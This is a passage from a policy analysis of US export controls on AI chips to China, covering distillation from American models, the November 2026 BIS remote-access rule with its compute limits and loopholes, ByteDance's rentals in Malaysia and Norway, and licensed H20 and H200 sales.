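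Some developers have trained models on Chinese chips. Hugging Face reports that Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to train an existing model further, and that Ant Group trained a model on a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon chips. Zhipu AI has also trained on Huawei chips, and Meituan apparently trained LongCat-2.0 without any Nvidia chips. These cases show that training without Nvidia is possible, but not that it is as fast or as cheap. The weights of Ant's October 2026 model match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Ant apparently still preferred Nvidia's chips when it could get them, despite its years of experience with Chinese ones.

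### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

The timing suggests that export controls pushed Chinese developers toward domestic chips. Huawei launched its Ascend AI chips in 2018, but Chinese developers rarely took them seriously until the United States cut off Nvidia's best chips in 2022. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market then started to fall from 95 percent, and the use of Chinese chips rose sharply in 2025. Hugging Face calls the controls a "catalyst", though its evidence is a correlation.

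However, China was trying to make its own advanced chips before the United States first restricted AI chips. SMIC had been producing 7-nanometer chips since July 2021, more than a year before those controls, according to Allen, and the first state chip fund is older still. American pressure may still have been a cause, because the restrictions on Huawei and on lithography machines also came before the AI chip controls. Beijing has also created demand for Chinese chips. In late 2025, when Washington was again allowing sales of the H20, Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to cancel their Nvidia orders.

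China probably has advanced chip factories mostly because of Beijing's policy, but private companies began buying Chinese chips and writing software for them largely because of the export controls. Extra customers can speed up production only if the factories can expand, and separate American controls on chipmaking tools make that harder. The tool controls also had an unintended effect. The two companies that sold their tools to SMIC had stockpiled them because they expected tighter rules.

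### Learning from American models

Chinese developers may owe part of their progress to distillation, and its effect is hard to separate from that of restricted chips. For example, Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that American officials accused Moonshot of using both distillation and restricted chips to build Kimi K3.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, collects the numbers of exchanges with Claude models that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies: 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these figures, and they cover different periods. If they are roughly right, the amount of distillation doesn't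 explain which Chinese company is ahead, because Moonshot built the strongest Chinese model of the summer with about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba. But Moonshot may also have used other American models or avoided detection more often.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model with several times less computing power. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold reduction in data. Distillation also requires relatively little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

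Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on a hard science test. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model 33.8 percent. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, but thinks it could narrow the gap severalfold. That would be about enough to explain why Chinese models are five to eight months behind rather than 12 to 20.

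Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the effect of distillation is overstated. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that uses distillation itself. In this account, a stronger model's answers mostly give training a good start, and the big gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model can learn to reason this way without any examples to copy. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay experts, though this is slower and costs more than distillation.

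If Beren is right, chips matter more, because a model has to make a very large number of attempts and each one takes computing power. The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence against this view, since better defenses against distillation seem to have slowed at least one company. Kimi K3's weak results at breaking into software, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, are harder to interpret. Learning from another model's answers might well make a model strong in some areas and weak in others, but so might a developer's focus on popular coding tests.

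The effects of chips and distillation also multiply, since a developer needs chips to train on the answers it has collected. It therefore makes sense to ask how much worse Kimi K3 would be if Moonshot had lost one and kept the other, but not what percentage of the model came from each, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list further American contributions, including espionage, researchers who return to China, and American models that help with research. They think distillation deserves the most attention because its effect may be large and American companies can do something about it.

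### Evidence that would settle the question

The release dates of Chinese models in 2027 will be the easiest evidence to get. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases a much better model every six months, its forecast was wrong or it found replacements. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation at about the same time as the US government restricted chip rentals. Comparing companies would help separate these causes. Meituan says it trained on specialized AI chips, so it should lose little from the chip rule. If its progress slowed as much as Moonshot's, the loss of chips would be an unlikely cause.

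An experiment could more cleanly separate the effect of computing power from the effect of training on a stronger model's answers. A developer could train the same model four times, with all or half of the computing power, and with or without those answers. This would be very expensive at the scale of Kimi K3. Smaller versions would be affordable, but the results might not hold for the largest models.

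Outsiders now have to guess what share of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's computing power came from restricted chips. Accounts of the two companies' spending on computing power for research, broken down by type of chip and country, would show it. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total research spending on computing power when they went public, which let Epoch AI check whether companies that follow the leaders need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figures fit that idea, but Z.ai's didn't.

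## Whether renting chips abroad should need a license

Moonshot's forecast about losing its overseas chips suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer depends heavily on computers outside China. Until November 2026, such a developer could generally rent them without anyone needing a US license. A new rule now requires one for large rentals, because a B200 trains a model just as well in Malaysia as in Inner Mongolia. But the one in Malaysia probably belongs to a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, so the United States has some influence over how that company uses it.

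### Why renting was not exporting

Export law deals mostly with things that cross borders. Shipping a chip abroad is an export, and so is sending software code abroad or letting foreigners download it, but logging in to somebody else's computer is not. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreign customers could run on an American server but couldn't download.

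Chinese developers could get nearly everything they wanted from a restricted chip without possessing it. An AI developer mainly wants the results of a chip's calculations, which a data center can send anywhere. Months of training on thousands of rented chips produce a set of weights that fits on a few hard drives. Treating rental differently from export makes sense for most goods, because someone who rents time on a machine can't take it apart, resell it or install it in a missile.

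### ByteDance's chips in Malaysia

On March 12, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, according to Reuters. Each system is a rack of 72 chips, for a total of about 36,000. ByteDance planned to use them for AI research outside China and to serve customers worldwide.

According to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster* (Tom's Hardware), Aolani would formally own and operate the racks, which it would get from Aivres, a company that assembles servers with Nvidia chips. ByteDance would only rent the machines, so nobody would sell a restricted chip to a Chinese company. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal as long as the cluster itself complied with the export controls.

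The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* reports that Aolani told the Journal it was operating with about $100 million of hardware. The new racks would cost more than $2.5 billion, or 25 times as much. A company of that size could hardly order them without a very large tenant already committed. ByteDance was close to being the buyer in economic terms, although the law treated it as Aolani's customer.

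Aolani has since expanded its plans. In September it announced a deal with Nvidia under which it expects to install 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of over 48,000. Its press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026), mentions revenue sharing and "credit support". In October, Aolani signed letters of intent that would raise its planned capacity in Malaysia from about 80 megawatts to as much as 580, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Huang said one of Nvidia's data-center machines uses 200,000 watts, so 580 megawatts would run about 2,900 of them. Aolani says the new sites will serve large cloud companies and AI developers from around the world, but does not name them.

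The Decoder reports that ByteDance was also discussing chip capacity in Indonesia. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

### From a bill to a rule

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control the use of restricted items over a network, overturning the position BIS took in 2009. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Few votes on China policy are that lopsided, which suggests that by then hardly anyone in the House was willing to defend unlimited rentals.

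The Commerce Department dealt first with purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, in guidance it published on May 31. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that nobody knew how many chips such subsidiaries had received in the previous year. The guidance didn't require data centers to switch off chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. It also didn't restrict rentals.

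BIS released the rule on rentals in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang. The scandal may well have sped it up, but BIS had been asking for comments on the problem since 2023. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule might help the department answer its critics. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce issued it under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

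Oddly, BIS said it hadn't written its own rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to interpret the rule and decide on license applications, so it may matter that others drafted it.

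### Who needs a license

The main provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, controls what the chips are used for rather than declaring renting to be an export. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

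The rule covers a data center in any country, including Norway or Japan, if it has enough Chinese tenants, although Johnson describes the rule as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

Operators, as well as suppliers, can need a license. Suppose a Thai operator buys chips to serve Thai banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI developer. US regulations treat a change in a chip's use or user within a country as a "transfer", so the operator now needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

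Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That is a strong threat to an operator like Aolani, which hopes to buy tens of thousands more chips, but a much weaker one to an operator that has all the chips it wants, since those will keep working. The same deadline seems to apply to chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought for themselves before May 31, which the guidance had left running.

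The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat. ByteDance has more use for this exemption than almost any other company, because choosing videos is TikTok's main business. But the chips that recommend videos can also train language models, and the two kinds of work may look much alike from outside. To rely on the exemption, an operator would have to trust its tenant or inspect the tenant's work, and many tenants would refuse an inspection.

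A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries "higher-than-normal", and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The Philippines, where Aolani plans to install some of its new chips, isn't on the list.

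### How many chips the limit allows

A "significant volume" of computing power means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Since a B200 counts for about 2.5 H100s, and an H100's TPP is 15,832, a B200's is roughly 40,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

Four racks of 72 chips contain 288, just under the limit, and a fifth would exceed it. The limit is about 758 chips for H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import more than twice that much computing power every year without a license.

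| Cluster | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four racks of Blackwells | 288 | Just under 1 |
| MiniMax-M3 (DePue's best estimate) | 500 to 600 Blackwells | About 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (as disclosed) | 2,048 H800s | 2.7 |
| Kimi K3 (DePue's best estimate) | 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells | 7 to 10 |
| ByteDance's project in Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | 120 |

The limit is thus well below the best estimates for recent Chinese training runs. But a developer can train a model on fewer chips for longer. If a Blackwell does 2.5 times as much work as an H800, 300 Blackwells would have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about five months rather than two. By DePue's estimates, training Kimi K3 on them would have taken 1 to 2.5 years, and the model would have been badly out of date by then.

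A developer could therefore still train a modest-sized model or run many experiments under the limit, but couldn't build a leading model at a competitive speed. Lowering the limit would make even this work harder, but it would also cover many more customers who have nothing to do with leading models, such as a Chinese carmaker with two racks of chips.

### Knowing who the tenant is

The rule requires data center operators to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Company registers in many countries name only the immediate shareholders, who may themselves be companies registered elsewhere. A tenant can also let other companies use the chips it rents, which is why the rule covers indirect access. An operator in Johor could check its tenant carefully and still miss a developer in Beijing that rents from the tenant.

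One of ByteDance's rentals in Europe was not that well hidden. ByteDance used more than 2,000 B200s in Norway, about seven times the new limit, through a Singapore subsidiary named Spring. Spring accounted for 73 percent of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, the data center's British operator. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Nscale's filings for an American stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. No operator could plausibly say that it had never checked who owned a customer providing nearly three quarters of its revenue.

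The size of these rentals makes the checks more reasonable. At DePue's estimate of $70,000 per chip, a tenant at the limit is using about $21 million of equipment. A landlord or a bank would ask a customer of that size who its owners are, and the rule requires a data center to do much the same. It will probably work well against large companies that rent in a subsidiary's name, but badly against tenants that set out to deceive the operator. Those tenants would, however, lose the main advantage of renting over smuggling, which was that renting was legal.

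### Splitting the work

A Chinese developer that wants 2,500 chips could rent 250 from each of ten operators, keeping each operator below the limit. The rule partly addresses this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with ten connected buildings therefore can't treat each as separate. Ten unrelated operators can still treat their sites as separate unless the developer connects them itself, and the operators might not know if it did.

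The limited speed of connections between data centers helps the rule work. Nvidia links neighboring H100s at 900 gigabytes per second. A fast connection between data centers carries 100 gigabits, or 12.5 gigabytes, per second, which is 72 times slower, and hundreds of chips would have to share it. Engineers can reduce how often the sites need to exchange data, but training one large model across ten rented sites would still be slow and awkward.

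A developer can easily split other work across sites, including experiments with small models, serving users, and generating the attempts at problems that reinforcement learning needs. If it moved all this to small rentals abroad, it could keep its best chips at home for training. The limit therefore restricts large training runs much better than it restricts total computing power. To catch a developer that splits its rentals, someone would have to compare the customer lists of operators in several countries.

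It is also unclear how the limit applies to several tenants in one building. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for both "an entity" and "companies". If three unrelated Chinese companies rented 200 Blackwells each, together they would be at twice the limit, though none would reach it alone. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the limit and how BIS adds up computing power. The effect on multi-site operators could be large, and some may decide to keep Chinese customers in a separate building.

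### Whether earlier rentals were legal

Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before it took effect. If BIS thinks some of those arrangements already needed a license, it could in principle punish companies for deals they made in 2025, when Nvidia and most lawyers thought renting was allowed.

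Operators have a good defense. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its rules, and Wiley's lawyers conclude that US export controls didn't bar such access before November. The government's best argument would probably be about the sale of the chips, because the rule describes existing law as requiring a license to export chips "for" companies headquartered in China. A supplier that built a cluster to order for one Chinese tenant might have exported the chips for that tenant, even though someone else owned them. On that reading, a project like ByteDance's would be at greater legal risk than a cloud company that rented out chips it already had.

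BIS would have trouble defending such a broad reading, because it knew about overseas rentals for years and in 2023 asked cloud companies how it should deal with them. A regulator doesn't usually ask for advice on restricting something it has already banned. But even a weak claim can help BIS, because an operator that fears an investigation of its past rentals has a reason to apply for a license quickly and answer questions about its tenants.

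### The cost to Malaysia and its neighbors

Malaysia probably has the most to lose among the five listed countries. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion), according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects that depend on Chinese customers might struggle to get funding. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

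That estimate is less alarming than it sounds because, according to the same source, operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed, to fix the price, and had set aside half of it for Chinese customers they expected to get. Some of that capacity might never have existed anyway. Data centers that serve online shops and social media should also be safer, partly because of the exemption for recommender systems.

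The license requirement for the five countries may do more lasting harm to local companies than the limit on Chinese tenants. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers now has to wait for a US license before it can receive its chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't. Supporters of the rule can reply that American investigators can more easily reach a company with an American parent, and that smugglers have used companies in this region. That justifies more scrutiny of Malaysian buyers, but not necessarily treating an established bank the same as a trading company with five employees.

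Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply and that the government would ask Washington to clarify the rules on licenses and on serving third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said he had not yet received evidence that tenants in Malaysia had reexported chips illegally. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) also reports a call for clearer guidance for companies. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, the government had its investment agency tell data centers not to host or serve them.

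On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but wouldn't accept similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His description doesn't match the November rule, which covers chips coming into Malaysia and who uses them there, so he may have been referring to a wider trade negotiation. Still, he made it fairly clear that this cooperation won't extend to turning away Chinese investors.

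He has limited room to bargain. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in those nine months, investing about 60 billion ringgit to China's 38 billion. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. That threat could eventually push governments toward Chinese suppliers, but for now they have few alternatives to American chips.

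China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### A move to Chinese providers

If Chinese developers can't rent Nvidia chips from Aolani, they may rent Chinese chips from a Chinese cloud company instead, and some Southeast Asian customers may follow. Alibaba opened its sixth data center in Malaysia in November and aims to replace foreign AI chips, according to ServerNews' *Алибaба запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026). Huang's argument about Huawei applies here, because every Chinese developer that leaves a foreign Nvidia data center is a possible customer for Chinese hardware, and each one that adapts its software makes the next switch easier.

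In the short run, Chinese chipmakers can't supply many of these customers, because their chips are scarce and any that Alibaba installs in Johor are unavailable to developers in Hangzhou. Sending chips abroad would spread Chinese technology without adding to China's computing power. The risk will grow if Huawei and its suppliers overcome their shortage of memory, because Washington would then be keeping Chinese developers from using Nvidia's chips abroad just when they had a reasonable alternative.

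### Licenses with conditions

Under the rule, BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal, so it could approve some rentals with conditions. For example, it might let a Chinese company use a Malaysian data center to serve customers in Indonesia but not to train models, and require the operator to keep records of how the chips are used. That would preserve some of Nvidia's sales, and US officials would learn more about Chinese developers' work than they can from chips in Inner Mongolia.

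It would be hard to check that a tenant keeps to the conditions. Serving a model and generating attempts for reinforcement learning both mostly involve running a finished model, so they might be hard to tell apart from records of a chip's activity. BIS could instead cap the number of chips, which is easier to verify, but enough chips to be useful to ByteDance would also be enough to train a leading model. Existing data centers that want to keep large Chinese tenants must have their licenses by mid-February 2027, and BIS's decisions on their applications will determine whether the rule limits rentals or effectively bans them.

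## Licensed sales to China and the Gulf

BIS tried conditional licenses on direct sales to China, first for the H20 and then for the much stronger H200, well before it offered them for rentals. Supporters hoped that Chinese companies able to buy a good American chip legally would have less reason to smuggle a better one or to buy from Huawei. The policy has hardly been tested so far, mostly because Beijing has let in few of the chips.

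### The H20

In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the quarter that ended that July, according to the earnings call transcript on AlphaStreet. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), so it is poor for training, but its memory is fast and it runs trained models well.

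In July the administration reversed itself and said it would license H20 sales. In August it announced that the government would take 15 percent of the proceeds from Nvidia and AMD. The payment plan was on weak legal ground because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government hadn't published a regulation to put the plan into effect, according to Fortune (2025).

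Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of its November 2025 earnings call, which also mentions stronger Chinese competition. By then Beijing had summoned Nvidia over supposed backdoors in the chip and had reportedly told companies to cancel their orders. The U.S. government's 15 percent share of those sales would be about $7.5 million, a very small return for reversing its ban.

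### What the January 2026 rule allows

In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Under the rule, BIS reviews license applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

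| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | Roughly 40,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The MI325X's TPP is less than 1 percent below the limit, so BIS presumably set the limit to fit existing products. The H20 is far below both limits, but Nvidia made it for China, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a chip on sale in the United States.

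The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for exports to a Chinese company's offices anywhere else. Alibaba therefore has a much better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia, even though American investigators can check chips more easily in Malaysia.

BIS also still refuses shipments from third countries by default. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. The US government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Because this is a tax on imports, it avoids the constitutional problem with the H20 arrangement.

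An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to make a series of certifications about its supply, its customer and the chips themselves.

An exporter may send China at most half the computing power it has shipped to American customers in the same product since that product went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 1.6 million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send 800,000 to China. The limit stops growing once American buyers move on to newer chips. The exporter must also certify that its sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, and won't use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American users. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that the big cloud companies were sold out, so it may have relied quite heavily on the allowance for normal lead times.

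**Testing.** An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test each shipment there to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter said. It can test a sample rather than every chip. The test would catch an exporter that mislabeled stronger chips, but it does not affect where the chips go afterwards.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also describe the physical security at the customer's site and how the customer screens whoever uses the chips.

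**Remote use.** The exporter must give BIS a list of any cloud customers who will use the chips and are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have an ultimate parent there. A buyer that is a cloud company also needs BIS's approval to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the license application didn't name. Alibaba is a cloud company that publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the rule would stop it from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s without that approval.

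BIS reserves the right to check these certifications by any method it chooses. Checks are harder in China than almost anywhere else because BIS officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site. Nvidia's general counsel told Congress that he knew of no checks by Nvidia there. BIS can probably enforce the conditions on volume and testing, because they apply before the chips leave the United States. It is much less able to enforce the conditions on customers and remote use.

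Lawmakers objected to the rule as soon as it came out. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia's chips went freely to the Chinese Communist Party, it "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The same lawmakers, along with witnesses, doubted that China would soon overtake the United States without the chips.

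### Requested, approved and delivered

For most of 2026, outsiders knew roughly which companies had licenses but not how many chips the licenses covered. On November 19, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the license applications. The records cover chips from both Nvidia and AMD, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) reports that the approvals date from May 11 or earlier.

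| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All buyers | About 3.4 million | 879,868 |

BIS thus approved about a quarter of what companies requested. It approved the full amount requested for three of the four named buyers but only 8 percent for Alibaba. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

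All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The listing doesn't by itself mean BIS broke its own rule, because the list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and BIS has a separate definition of a military user. But it is awkward for one department to call a company part of China's military effort while another certifies it as a civilian customer. The committee also said Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries for some of the sales.

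Very few of the chips had arrived by July 14, when Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was so small that "it's trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, after Beijing began approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland.

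Beijing wanted most of the chips kept out of the mainland, and Washington would normally refuse to let Chinese companies install them outside China. Hong Kong was practically the only place both governments would accept, since US export rules treat it as part of China. But Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

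Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes. In July, The Information had reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in all, for training only, because it wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

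The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, and less than $1 billion in the quarter before. At $28,000 per chip, roughly the value of the chips in the Hsu smuggling case, those sales amount to about 120,000 chips at most. Either the two sources were wrong, or Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to China.

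On November 17, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent. Politics may have played a part, since Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls the same day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Nvidia also had little revenue to lose. The Chinese sales made up about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion it reported for the quarter, and Beijing was blocking most of what it could have sold next.

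### Whether legal chips replace smuggled ones

If licensed H200s had reached China freely, smugglers and Huawei should both have lost customers. A company that can buy an H200 from Nvidia for around $28,000, with a warranty and technical support, has no reason to pay a middleman several times as much for one without either. Huawei's chips are worse than the H200. This substitution argument is plausible, at least for older chips.

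The objection is that licensed chips would mostly add to China's total rather than replace smuggled ones. If nearly all the approved chips were H200s, each worth about one H100, and all of them had arrived, they would have amounted to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's middle estimate for everything smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000, so China would have ended up with 220,000 more even if the licensed chips had replaced all the smuggled ones. They wouldn't have replaced them all, because Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and an H200 is less than half as powerful.

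Taking customers away from Huawei wouldn't reduce the total much either, as long as Huawei can sell every chip it gets made. China would then have both the H200s and the Huawei chips.

China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding 880,000 would have moved Chinese developers forward by two to three months, and adding the 200,000 or fewer that Beijing was reportedly ready to admit would have moved them forward by less than one month. These are rough estimates from the formula for converting computing power into months.

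Prices are the best evidence so far on what happened to smuggling. In late October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. If legal chips had been replacing smuggled ones in any quantity, the price should have fallen. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that this was a quote and not a confirmed sale, and a Chinese university paid much less that month, though its price of 437,350 yuan (about $61,500) per H200 was still more than twice $28,000.

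Too few licensed chips had arrived to test the substitution argument, so the high price doesn't refute it. The price may even support part of the argument. Chinese companies evidently wanted H200s badly, and if Beijing released 600,000 of them from Hong Kong, smugglers would probably have to cut their Hopper prices sharply.

They could probably keep selling Blackwells, though. The same source said sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. If that server also holds eight chips and each is worth about 2.5 H100s, the buyer pays 1 million yuan per H100-equivalent, compared with 750,000 yuan for the H200 server. Buyers were apparently willing to pay about a third more for the same computing power to get the newer chips, which need less space and exchange data faster. Some of them would switch to H200s if these were cheap, but a developer that wants to train a leading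 model would still have good reason to smuggle or rent Blackwells. The US still doesn't allow direct sales of Blackwells to China, and some members of Congress want to forbid them by law.

Other evidence from 2026 is of limited use because it mostly concerns the period before licensed chips arrived. In April, four months after Trump had allowed H200 sales, House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford and Mast said that China was still relying on smuggling and remote access (House Intelligence Committee 2026). But none of those H200s had arrived by then, so smugglers did not yet face competition from licensed sales. Developers had started nearly all, and perhaps all, of the Chinese models that match Blackwell before the first licensed deliveries in August. The known smuggling prosecutions mostly concern shipments from 2023 to 2025.

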